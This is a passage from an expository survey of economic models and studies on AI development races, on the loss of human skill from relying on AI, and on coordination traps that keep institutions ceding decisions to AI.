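In the models described so far, firms choose only once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms decide at every moment whether to continue developing the technology. Until both stop, they risk a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. A firm that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning from the technology it has, less what its rival takes by moving ahead.

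In one of their examples, continuing to develop its technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 a year because the market grows, and by another 0.5 a year because the firm takes customers from a rival that stands still. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half every year. A firm that expects its rival to stand still will continue until the disaster rate matches its combined gain of 0.8, which takes three and a half years. In one equilibrium, both firms do this, and the chance that disaster strikes before they stop is 78%. If they could agree on a common stopping date, neither would gain customers by continuing. With only the 0.3 from market growth to gain, they would stop after one year and face a 22% chance of disaster.

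During the two and a half years in between, each firm would go on even if the other had stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Later, as the technology advances, the risk becomes so high that each would rather stop if the other did, and the race becomes a coordination problem.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they do stop at that point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. But if detection is slow, the firm that stops first loses customers and remains exposed to the disaster until its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is slow enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If detection is fast enough and payoffs meet a further condition, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium.

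Distrust has a similar effect. In a version of the model with constant risk, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, while two rational firms seldom do so if it is weak. In between, they may stop at once or race until disaster, and better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting to see whether its rival stops first.

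### Races between states

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two states could agree to go slowly. In their model, exactly one state builds AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If only one state accelerates, the slower one still builds AGI with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both states' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk.

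Accelerating alone raises a state's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a coordination game. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, it is worth 2. One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **c = 1: goes slowly** | 6 | 3 |
| **c = 1: accelerates** | 7 | 5 |
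| **c = 3: goes slowly** | 6 | 1 |
| **c = 3: accelerates** | 5 | 3 |

A higher shared risk makes it possible for both states to go slowly, but it never rules out the race. Even if c were 100, a state whose rival accelerates would suffer that loss anyway, so it might as well try to come first.

Abraham and colleagues also let states choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1, suppose that each state earns 1 a round if both go slowly and 0.8 if both accelerate, and that a state accelerating alone earns 1.2. The states agree to go slowly, and if either breaks the deal, both will accelerate from then on. Keeping the deal is then an equilibrium as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below one half. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive too soon for the punishment to deter cheating.

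Abraham and colleagues keep this chance constant. If it instead rises as research advances, and both states can foresee that it will exceed one half, they know the deal will eventually break down. The threat to end the deal then deters much less, even long before it breaks down. The threat also fails if a state can't detect that its rival has accelerated.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but the dominant equilibrium in Root's single-round game is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike strengthens the incentives to compete. Only a buildup of risks that threaten both countries could create conditions for cooperation. The two RAND studies reach different conclusions about whether repetition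 helps, which suggests that its effect depends on what the states earn and what they can do to each other while they wait.

### What people do in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to this kind of pressure. It analysed the choices of 338 online participants from 172 pairs, in which each person played a company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company one step forward, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or both shared them if they were level. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds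 in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Races lasted nine rounds on average. Over nine rounds, two companies that always play Safe get 59 points each. If both always play Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum setback risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%, so racing hurts both only in the two riskier groups. Even in those groups, a company is strongly tempted to play Unsafe. Against a rival that always plays Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to win. With the 90% maximum, that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the company can expect 99 points.

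The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered. Participants played Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The study's main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, which is weaker evidence because researchers can look for many patterns after the fact.

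The clearest pattern was imitation. In a level race, a player who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. The effect in the study's title, that players who are behind take more risks, is less certain. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

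Han and co-authors earlier built evolutionary models of AI races, in which developers tend to copy whatever has worked well for others rather than work out an equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han use such a model to interpret their data. When selection is fairly strong, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the most successful strategy starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move, and at 90% it starts with Safe and then copies. Unsafe development can thus spread without developers looking ahead, just as oversight could disappear through selection among banks.

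In the experiment, a setback hurt only the company that took the risk. Developers in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race because a disaster would hurt everyone, including those who held back. The experiment did not test how people respond to a shared risk of this kind.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing often argue that a country or company has to race whatever its rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this argument as a prisoner's dilemma and reject it. They argue that racing sacrifices safety, that its benefits may be smaller than they seem, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. Another critique, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, bases the payoffs on the value of winning, the harm of losing and the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. It assumes that losing is as bad as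 winning is good, because the winner takes from the loser.

We can use that assumption to see what the disagreement is about. Suppose winning is worth 10 to either side, losing is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −100 to both. If neither races, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Only the risk of disaster varies in the table.

| Risk if one side races | Risk if both race | If the rival holds back: race, or hold back | If the rival races: race, or hold back | Result |
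|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4.5, or 0 | −10, or −14.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 25% | −12, or 0 | −25, or −28 | Coordination game |
| 20% | 35% | −12, or 0 | −35, or −28 | Holding back is dominant |

A side would race against a rival that holds back only if AGI is worth building for a developer with no competition. With these payoffs, that requires a risk below 1 in 11. At a higher risk, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

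If the rival is already racing, the case for joining depends on how much danger a second racer adds. At a risk of 20%, joining is worthwhile only if it adds less than 8 percentage points. At a risk of 90%, it must add less than 1 point, because there is little left to win. Someone who is nearly certain that AGI would be a disaster whoever builds it therefore has hardly any reason to join, and would be making a mistake by racing. Abraham and colleagues' game cannot represent this case because c is the same whether one state accelerates or both do. They list this among the assumptions that further work could change.

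Developers watch one another, so one developer's choice can affect whether its rivals race. A prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves leaves out this influence. Suppose a rival is sure to race if we race but only 60% likely to race if we hold back. With the payoffs in the first row of the table, racing then gives −10 and holding back gives 0.6 × −14.5 = −8.7. Holding back is therefore better, even though the payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma.

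These results depend on what each developer believes about the risk, and developers may disagree. One who trusts the figures in the first row will race whatever the others do. A more worried rival who believes the figures in the second row would have held back willingly, but now does better by racing too. One optimistic developer can therefore be enough to start a race that all the others would have preferred to avoid.

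Developers' public statements don't settle which game they are in. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answer. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a developer would still pause if its rivals had already stopped and could not detect that it was continuing.

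## Why might an institution be unable to take decisions back?

A bank that regrets handing its loan decisions to software can go back to loan officers only if somebody still knows how to judge a loan. People keep such skills through practice, and they lose that practice when AI makes the decisions. In the race models, loss of control is permanent by assumption, and fading skill is one possible reason for that permanence.

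### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

Experiments show that people learn less when AI does the work for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn a new software library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish the work significantly faster, and scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz that everyone then took without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise code written by AI.

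How participants used the assistant mattered. Four let it write all the code, took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only conceptual questions, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group.

The programmers failed to gain a new skill, which is different from losing an old one. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested a skill that most adults already have. In their second experiment, 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that the researchers then took away without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used AI got 71% right and the others got 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers got 65%,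 while those who had asked for hints got 76%. But the session took about fifteen minutes, so the result may reflect a brief drop in effort rather than a lasting loss of ability.

Studies of experienced professionals last longer but have weaker designs. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 cancer specialists and administrators at a hospital system that had begun to use AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans, said they had become slower at planning by hand. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers never measured skill before and after, so the evidence is mostly self-reported. When a physicist asked for time to practise without AI, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that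 when we're 15% faster," which shows why a hospital might do nothing about the problem.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that after hospitals introduced AI, their experienced doctors detected fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in examinations without it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures did not fall significantly.

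*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Usage data cover many people but record only how they use the skills they already have, while experiments can measure learning only on a small scale. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds in field data that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones. This is what we would expect if they relied on AI, but the paper does not establish that AI is the cause. We can be fairly confident that people who let AI do their work learn less from that work. We know much less about how quickly experts forget, and nobody has yet measured the loss of skill across a whole institution.

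### Why a well-informed manager would let skill fade

A manager who foresees the loss may still not limit the use of AI. Caosun and Aral (2026) show in *The Augmentation Trap* that even a manager who foresees everything may choose a path on which output ends up lower than before.

A manager decides what share u of a worker's job to give to AI. The worker's skill is S, which is also what she produces in a year without AI. In the simplest case, AI adds the same amount whoever uses it, and

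output = S + αu − γu².

Here α measures how productive the AI is, and γ reflects that the easiest tasks go to AI first, so each further task brings less. Skill grows with practice and fades without it:

yearly change in S = κ × [full skill × (1 − u) − S].

A worker who gives an eighth of her job to AI therefore ends up with seven eighths of her full skill, and κ determines how fast her skill reaches that level.

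Let full skill be 1, κ = 0.3, γ = 1 and α = 1, and suppose the manager discounts future output at a rate of δ = 0.1 a year. The best choice is

u = [α − κ/(δ + κ)]/(2γ) = (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.125.

With AI, output jumps from 1 to about 1.11 and then declines as skill fades. It falls below 1 after almost seven years and settles near 0.98. The manager adopts AI anyway because the gains come before the losses. Discounted to the present, all future output is worth 10.16 with AI and 10.00 without it.

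She also has no reason to change her mind later. Once output has settled at 0.98, continuing to use AI is worth 9.84, while giving it up is worth only 9.69, because output would drop at once to 0.875 and take almost seven years of practice to get back to 0.98.

With these values, output ends up lower than before whenever α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range the manager doesn't use AI, and above it AI more than makes up for the lost skill.

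Caosun and Aral use the term "trap" only when one person makes the choice and another bears the loss, and the person who bears it would have been better off if nobody had adopted AI. This outcome doesn't qualify, because the manager knowingly accepts a worse future for a better present. But suppose she expects to leave in about three years and so discounts at a rate of one third a year. She then gives 26% of the job to AI. For a worker who discounts at 0.1, this path is worth 9.97, slightly less than the 10.00 she would have had without AI. The same conflict can arise between a manager and long-term shareholders.

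In this model, one manager decides for one worker, so there is no game. The worker's loss of skill also isn't persistent, because if AI became too expensive, the manager would stop using it and the worker would recover half of her lost skill in 2.3 years.

### A point of no return

Recovery is less certain when AI does the job almost as well without an expert as with one. Caosun and Aral argue that workers can then split permanently into two groups, with those above a certain skill level using little AI and continuing to improve, while those below it rely on AI until they have no skill left. The numerical example in the April 2026 version of their paper doesn't support this, because a worker without any skill would do better by giving up AI (worth 25) than by keeping it (worth 15). But their equations do produce a point of no return if AI is more productive than in that example.

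Suppose full skill is 5 and an institution that relies on its staff produces S a year. If it automates everything, it produces 3 + 0.3S. Skill is slow to build. When the staff do the work, they close a tenth of the gap to full skill each year, and when they don't, they lose a tenth of what they have. With δ = 0.1 again, all future output is worth:

| | Rely on staff | Automate everything |
|---|---|---|
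| **Staff have full skill** | 50 | 37.5 |
| **Staff have no skill left** | 25 | 30 |

An institution keeps its skilled staff if their skill is above about 1.4. Once skill has fallen below that level, the institution doesn't rebuild it, although it would be far better off if it had never lost it. The threshold is still about 1.4 if the institution also has the option of automating only part of the work.

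An institution could cross this line through a run of short-sighted managers. If each maximises only the current year's output, they start by automating a quarter of the work and automate more as skill declines. Skill falls below 1.4 after about eighteen years. A far-sighted manager who takes over at that point does best to keep automating, though they would never have started. The example derives the point of no return from costs and benefits, where Sahoo simply assumed it. It needs rather special conditions, however, because AI has to be worse than skilled staff but good enough that years of retraining aren't worth the wait.

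### When reliance follows results

Few people plan their use of AI decades ahead. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who gives more work to AI whenever it does better than she does, and less when it does worse. Her skill is s, the AI's skill is a, and she delegates a share p of her tasks. All three lie between 0 and 1. Skill and delegation change together:

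- change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − dps]
- change in p = kp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first line, she learns from the tasks she does herself and forgets at rate d through the tasks she delegates. In the second line, (1 − s)² and (1 − a)² measure how badly she and the AI perform, and k is how fast she adjusts.

If p never changed, her skill would settle at a single level wherever it started. When p responds to results, there are two stable end points, one where she has full skill and delegates nothing, and one where she has no skill and delegates everything. Each has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which she moves towards it.

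With Huang and Vishnoi's default values, a = 0.5 and d = 2, the boundary between the two basins is a rising curve through the point where skill is 0.5 and delegation is one third. Someone who starts with more skill and less delegation than at that point ends up fully skilled, and someone who starts with less skill and more delegation loses all her skill. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on which side of the curve she starts.

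Better AI makes the low-skill basin larger. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 11%. A person with a skill of 0.6 who delegates a fifth of her work would become an expert with the weaker AI but lose her skill with the better one. She won't notice any harm for a while. Huang and Vishnoi prove that someone who starts less skilled than the AI may perform better with it at first, but eventually does worse than if she had never used it.

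Allowing people to learn from the AI's answers weakens this result but doesn't eliminate it. If this learning is half as strong as forgetting, skill at the low end settles at 0.17 instead of zero. Taking the AI away would also restore full skill in this model, but recovery takes longer if the AI is removed later. Climbing back to a skill of 0.5 takes about 1.8 times as long from 0.01 as from 0.1.

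The model describes habit. Nobody in it looks ahead or responds to another player, so its end points are not equilibria in the game-theoretic sense. A ministry could easily form the same habit by sending more files to software every year that software made fewer mistakes than its staff. It would break the habit if it occasionally compared its staff's current performance with how well they could perform after a few years of practice.

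### When everyone's learning feeds shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what people learn from one another. A doctor needs general knowledge about a disease and specific knowledge about her patient. Her effort to understand one patient mostly helps that patient, but it also adds a little to general medical knowledge. If AI gives her accurate advice about each patient, she has less reason to make that effort. Her small contribution to general knowledge is then lost too, which she didn't take into account. This externality makes the model a game between many people.

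An example with illustrative numbers shows how the collapse works. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of a doctor's knowledge about her patient, where higher precision means smaller errors. If she makes an effort e and the AI's advice has accuracy a, then

- Y = 1 + 5e + a
- next period's X = 1/[1/(X + 10e) + 0.1]

The 0.1 accounts for knowledge going out of date as diseases and treatments change. A decision is right if her errors about the disease and the patient are both smaller than 1. She weighs the chance of this against the burden of effort, e^1.2/1.2. The table shows what happens if AI arrives when general knowledge is at its long-run level without AI.

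| AI accuracy | Right decisions at first | General knowledge in the long run | Right decisions in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 2.9 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 1.9 | 67% |
| 1 | 78% | 0 | 0% |

More accurate AI is better at first but worse later. At an accuracy of 0.5, the effort that doctors save almost makes up for their extra mistakes. At an accuracy of 1, general knowledge eventually disappears, and advice about individual patients is useless without it. The decline is slow, though, and at least 28% of decisions would still be right after fifty periods.

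Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a collapse of general knowledge requires two conditions. First, a 1% smaller reward for effort must reduce effort by more than 4% (in their example, it reduces effort by 5%). If people respond less than this, better AI still shrinks general knowledge but can't destroy it. Second, AI must be accurate enough. In the example, general knowledge disappears, whatever its starting level, once AI accuracy passes a threshold just above 0.8.

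Below the threshold, whether knowledge survives depends on its starting level. Without AI, it dies out only if it starts below 0.00014. With an AI accuracy of 0.5, it dies out if it starts below 0.013, so the range of starting levels that lead to collapse is about ninety times as wide.

AI could also produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues add such *synthetic data* to the model as a fixed amount of new knowledge each period, which keeps general knowledge from ever falling to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. They consider this realistic where a machine can check the results, as in games or formal proofs, and less realistic where answers are hard to check. The threat of collapse is therefore weaker in mathematics than in running a ministry.

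They propose making AI advice less accurate on purpose. A regulator would first ban the advice until people had rebuilt enough general knowledge, then allow it with a permanent limit on its accuracy. In the example, a temporary ban could be enough at an accuracy of 0.5, because knowledge would stay high afterwards. At an accuracy of 1, knowledge would start to fall again as soon as the ban ended, so only a permanent limit would help. Such a limit would be hard to defend, since today's patients would get worse advice for the benefit of later ones.

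Everyone in the model lives for one period, and their effort adds to general knowledge only in the next, so people who use AI today gain from it while their successors lose. People living in the same period aren't in a prisoner's dilemma with one another, because none of them would benefit if all the others worked harder. The outcome would be a trap only if the players lived long enough to suffer the loss, as institutions usually do.

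### How large could the loss be?

*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) fits a related model to data, but its players live longer. Workers have careers of about thirty years and weigh today's output against future skill. The AI learns from a shared record of what they do, so a worker who passes on the AI's answer adds almost nothing to the record. Each worker ignores how this affects the others, so they all use AI too much.

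Cai chooses the parameters so that wages before AI grow with experience as they do in the United States. On the model's skill scale, new workers can start as low as 13.5 and experts reach 29.6. With AI, workers above 25.5 become experts, while those below it settle at 16.4 and let AI do everything. They still learn something on the job, but far less than without AI. If new workers arrive with a range of skills, average skill falls from 25.5 to 20.3. If all of them start at the bottom, as graduates might, it falls to 16.8.

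A planner who took the shared record into account would cut AI's share of the work from 73% to 40% in the first case. This would make people 7.2% better off in the long run, but the gain shrinks to 1.5% after counting the years of lower output while workers rebuild their skills. In the second case, it shrinks from 11.8% to 0.3%. Even the planner would leave some of the least skilled workers dependent on AI, because a single career is too short for them to catch up.

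The results depend heavily on the assumption that people learn a quarter as much from work they give to AI as from work they do themselves. Cai bases this figure on short experiments. In one, students with unrestricted access to AI learned 83% as much as others over a month, which Cai converts into 11% over a year by raising 0.83 to the twelfth power. That is right only if the loss compounds every month. Cai also describes the colonoscopy study as randomised, although it was observational. The calibration shows that a skill trap is possible with plausible-looking numbers, but we shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

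### What the models leave out

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, everyone alive at the same time is identical, so when one person stops learning, they all do. But suppose that, in the example with an AI accuracy of 1, a tenth of doctors kept working as hard as they did before AI, perhaps because they enjoy it or because a university pays them to. General knowledge would then settle at about 1.3 instead of zero, and the other doctors would still get 62% of their decisions right. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, can stabilise knowledge in a similar way.

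The models also leave out teachers, so they probably overstate how easily lost skills can be recovered. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker regains lost skill just by practising. Real novices learn much of their trade from experienced colleagues, who eventually retire. If one in thirty leaves each year, as in Cai's model, and the institution trains no replacements, about half of the people who once did the job are gone after twenty years. Caosun and Aral warn that there may then be too few experts left to train the next generation.

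Perhaps nobody will need the lost skill. Few people regret that clerks no longer add up columns of figures by hand. Caosun and Aral's model includes cases like this, in which AI working alone produces more than a fully skilled person, so both short-run and long-run output rise. They also point out that people who hand over one skill may develop others. A programmer who writes less code may get better at designing systems.

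Cai replies that AI still needs people's skills because it learns from what they do. This argument is convincing only for work where good and bad results are hard to tell apart, and it gets weaker as AI learns more from its own successes and failures. A better reason to keep some skills is that people need them to notice when AI pursues the wrong aims. A bank doesn't need loan officers who can process files by hand if software does that better, but somebody at the bank must still be able to recognise a bad loan policy.

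### From a worker's skill to an institution's control

All four models measure how well people do their work, not who decides. Aghion and Tirole's model links loss of skill to loss of control if we assume that an unskilled principal needs more effort to judge a proposal. Suppose a principal's AI system is always informed, and she discovers that α, the degree to which its aims match hers, is 0.3 instead of the 0.9 she had assumed. If the disutility of informing herself is E²/2, as before, she now examines 70% of decisions instead of 10%. If she has lost so much skill that this disutility is five times as great, she examines only 14%, and the system goes on making the other 86%. She has the right to overrule it and a good reason to do so, but using that right often would take more effort than it is worth to her.

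An institution, unlike a single worker, can also regain a lost skill by hiring. A bank whose staff have forgotten how to judge a loan can recruit people from another bank, and may recover within months. How long recovery takes therefore depends on whether other institutions still employ people with the skill. None of the four models includes hiring, since they all describe individual workers.

An institution can lose the ability to take decisions back from AI because nobody is left who knows how to make them. When trained people move between institutions, training them becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of five banks can run a training programme that costs it 3 and is worth 1 to every bank, including its own. If all five train people, each gains 5 − 3 = 2. But a bank that stops saves 3 and loses only 1, so none of them trains anyone and all five gain nothing. Once the last experienced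 loan officers have retired, a bank that wants its lending decisions back has nobody to hire and nobody to teach its recruits.

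## Why can a bad equilibrium last when everyone prefers another?

Suppose a bank's directors want lending decisions made by people again instead of software, and its loan officers can still judge a loan. The directors may keep using the software anyway, because the gain from switching depends on what other banks do. If rivals, brokers and credit agencies all deal with one another through software, a bank that works at human speed will lose business. So every bank may keep using the software, even if each would gladly switch back if the others did too.

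### A game with two equilibria

Suppose a bank that keeps control gets a payoff of 5 if the other bank also keeps control and 0 if it doesn't, while a bank that cedes control gets 3 either way.

| | B keeps control | B cedes control |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A cedes control** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both banks keeping control is an equilibrium, and so is both ceding it. If A thinks that B will keep control with probability p, A expects 5p from keeping control and 3 from ceding it, so A keeps control only if it is at least 60% sure that B will too. B faces the same choice, so A must also consider whether B is at least 60% sure of A. Both banks would rather have 5, but they can keep getting 3 because each doubts that the other is confident enough to keep control.

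This equilibrium can outlast its causes. Suppose the software gets worse, and ceding control now has a payoff of only 1. Each bank would get five times as much if both kept control, and a bank needs to be only 20% sure that its rival will do so. But after ten years in which neither bank has employed people to decide on loans, each may see only a 5% chance that the other will start again, so both continue to cede control.

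Better AI makes it harder to go back. If ceding were worth 4.5, a bank would have to be 90% sure that its rival would go back too. If ceding were worth more than 5, neither bank would want to go back.

### Why mistakes can favour the worse outcome

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for predicting which equilibrium players will reach when a game has several. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player prefers it. Crawford (1997) explains in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that *risk dominance* roughly selects the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction, meaning the larger set of beliefs that make its choices best. In a symmetric game like the banks', the risk-dominant choice is the best one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. For that player, keeping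 control would be worth 2.5 and ceding it 3, so ceding is risk-dominant even though keeping control is payoff-dominant.

Two papers showed why risk dominance may matter more in the long run. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) modelled populations whose members usually adapt sensibly to what others have done but occasionally make mistakes. Over a long enough period, such a population typically spends almost all its time in one equilibrium, which Young calls *stochastically stable*. In games like the banks', that equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

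Suppose eleven institutions play the banks' game. Each keeps control if at least seven of the eleven (the 60% threshold, rounded up) did so last year, but has a 10% chance every year of doing the opposite by mistake. If all of them are keeping control, five mistakes in one year will make everyone cede it the next. Once all of them are ceding, it takes seven mistakes in one year to return to keeping control. Five or more mistakes happen about once in 360 years and seven or more about once in 44,000, so the group spends over 99% of its time ceding control, even though all its members would prefer to keep it.

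We shouldn't take this as a forecast. If mistakes have a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the group favours ceding even more strongly in the long run, but getting there from a state in which everyone keeps control would take about 23 million years on average. Change is much faster if institutions respond only to a few others. If the eleven are arranged in a circle and each deals only with its two neighbours, an institution with one ceding neighbour gets 2.5 on average from keeping control and 3 from ceding, so a single mistake spreads around the whole circle within ten years. With a 1% error rate, the first mistake happens after about ten years. For everyone to return to keeping control, all eleven would have to err in the same year.

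This theory favours ceding control only under some payoffs. If each institution got 7 instead of 5 when all kept control, it would need to be only 43% sure that the others would keep control to do so itself, and occasional mistakes would lead the group towards keeping control.

### What makes one institution's choice depend on another's

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, identified a property that several economic models of this kind share. They call it *strategic complementarity*, meaning that the more others do something, the more each player gains by doing more of it too. A game between identical players can have more than one symmetric equilibrium only if it has some complementarity. In the banks' coordination game, a bank's payoff from ceding control is 2 lower than from keeping it if the other bank keeps control, and 3 higher if the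 other bank cedes. In the original dilemma, ceding was better by 1 whatever the other bank did, so neither bank needed to guess the other's choice.

As more institutions hand decisions to AI, the rest could find it harder to keep people in charge, for several reasons. If lenders agree on an application form with four thousand fields because software reads it easily, a loan officer can no longer work from the form. A company that trains loan officers or sells tools for them needs enough customers to cover its fixed costs, and closes when too few are left. The clearest case is a market that runs at machine speed. If every trading desk waits for a person to approve each deal, none loses by waiting. Once the others trade in milliseconds, a desk that takes two minutes will miss the price it approved.

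*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how small accidents can decide which technology wins. Suppose that, before anyone has adopted either system, half of all institutions would get 3 more from one in which people decide, and half would get 3 more from one in which AI decides. They choose one after another in random order, and each adoption makes that system worth 0.2 more to later adopters. If the AI system gets 16 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 3.2, so even institutions that would rather have people decide choose AI. From then on the lead can only grow, which economists call *lock-in*. In this example, the two systems are equally likely to win, and lock-in happens after 256 adoptions on average.

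Institutions may not stay locked in to something they all dislike, because one of them can switch first and expect the others to follow. If bank A visibly and permanently brings back its loan officers, B's best response is to do the same, since B then gets 5 instead of 3. A can foresee this and go first. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, proved that an industry can't get stuck with an inferior standard in this way if all firms have the same preferences and know it. It can get stuck if firms are unsure of one another's preferences, because each may wait for another to start.

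Delay also discourages A from going first, because A gets 0 a year instead of 3 until B follows. If A discounts the future by 10% a year, going first is worthwhile only if B follows within about five years. Lock-in is therefore most plausible among institutions that know little about what the others want and are slow to change.

### Large groups and the weakest member

Experiments support the idea that people can fail to reach an outcome they all prefer. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people repeatedly choose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. According to Crawford, a participant's payoff in dollars was

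0.2 × the lowest effort in the group − 0.1 × own effort + 0.6.

Each member earned $1.30 if everyone chose an effort of 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Any effort that all members share is an equilibrium, because raising your effort alone costs money and lowering it reduces the minimum. But someone who chose 7 when another member chose 1 earned only $0.10.

In the first round, 31% of participants chose the highest effort (7) and only 2% the lowest (1), but the large groups still drifted towards the lowest. When the same people played in randomly matched pairs, effort showed little or no trend. Group size helps explain the difference, because choosing 7 over 1 makes sense only if a player thinks it at least 50% likely that all the others will choose 7. That requires being 50% sure of one partner in a pair, but about 95% sure of each of the other fourteen players in a group of fifteen, if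 they choose independently.

Later experiments by the same researchers, which Crawford also describes, suggest that how payoffs depend on the group's choices matters as much as the group's size. When payoffs depended on the middle effort in a group of nine, groups settled at the middle effort from the first round, which was usually too low, rather than falling to the lowest effort. In another version, eighteen people bid in an auction for nine places in this game. All eight groups then reached the best outcome within three to five rounds, whereas all six groups without an auction had ended up at worse ones. Everyone could see the price, and someone who pays a high price for a place must expect the group to do well.

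The large-group result applies most directly where one careless member can ruin the outcome for everybody, as when a single bank's failed software can bring down a payment system. In most industries, a firm that keeps people in charge needs enough others to do the same, but not all. Institutions can also talk to each other, which the participants could not do.

### Users who would pay to be rid of a product

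Social media provides evidence from an actual market. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They used real payments and asked for the price in three situations.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | demand $55 | demand $47 |
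| Leaving after other participants have been asked to leave | demand $39 | demand $37 |
| All participants at their university leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for all to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average user therefore demands money to quit alone but would give up money to make everyone quit. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average payment to make everyone quit TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when students who don't use it are included. Users' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. The researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which do little harm to people without them, and found that users wanted to keep those even when everyone would lose them.

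These averages may not hold for all users, because only 57% of people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants also thought it only about 45% likely that the researchers would carry out the joint Instagram deactivation, although those who thought it more likely wanted the platform gone even more.

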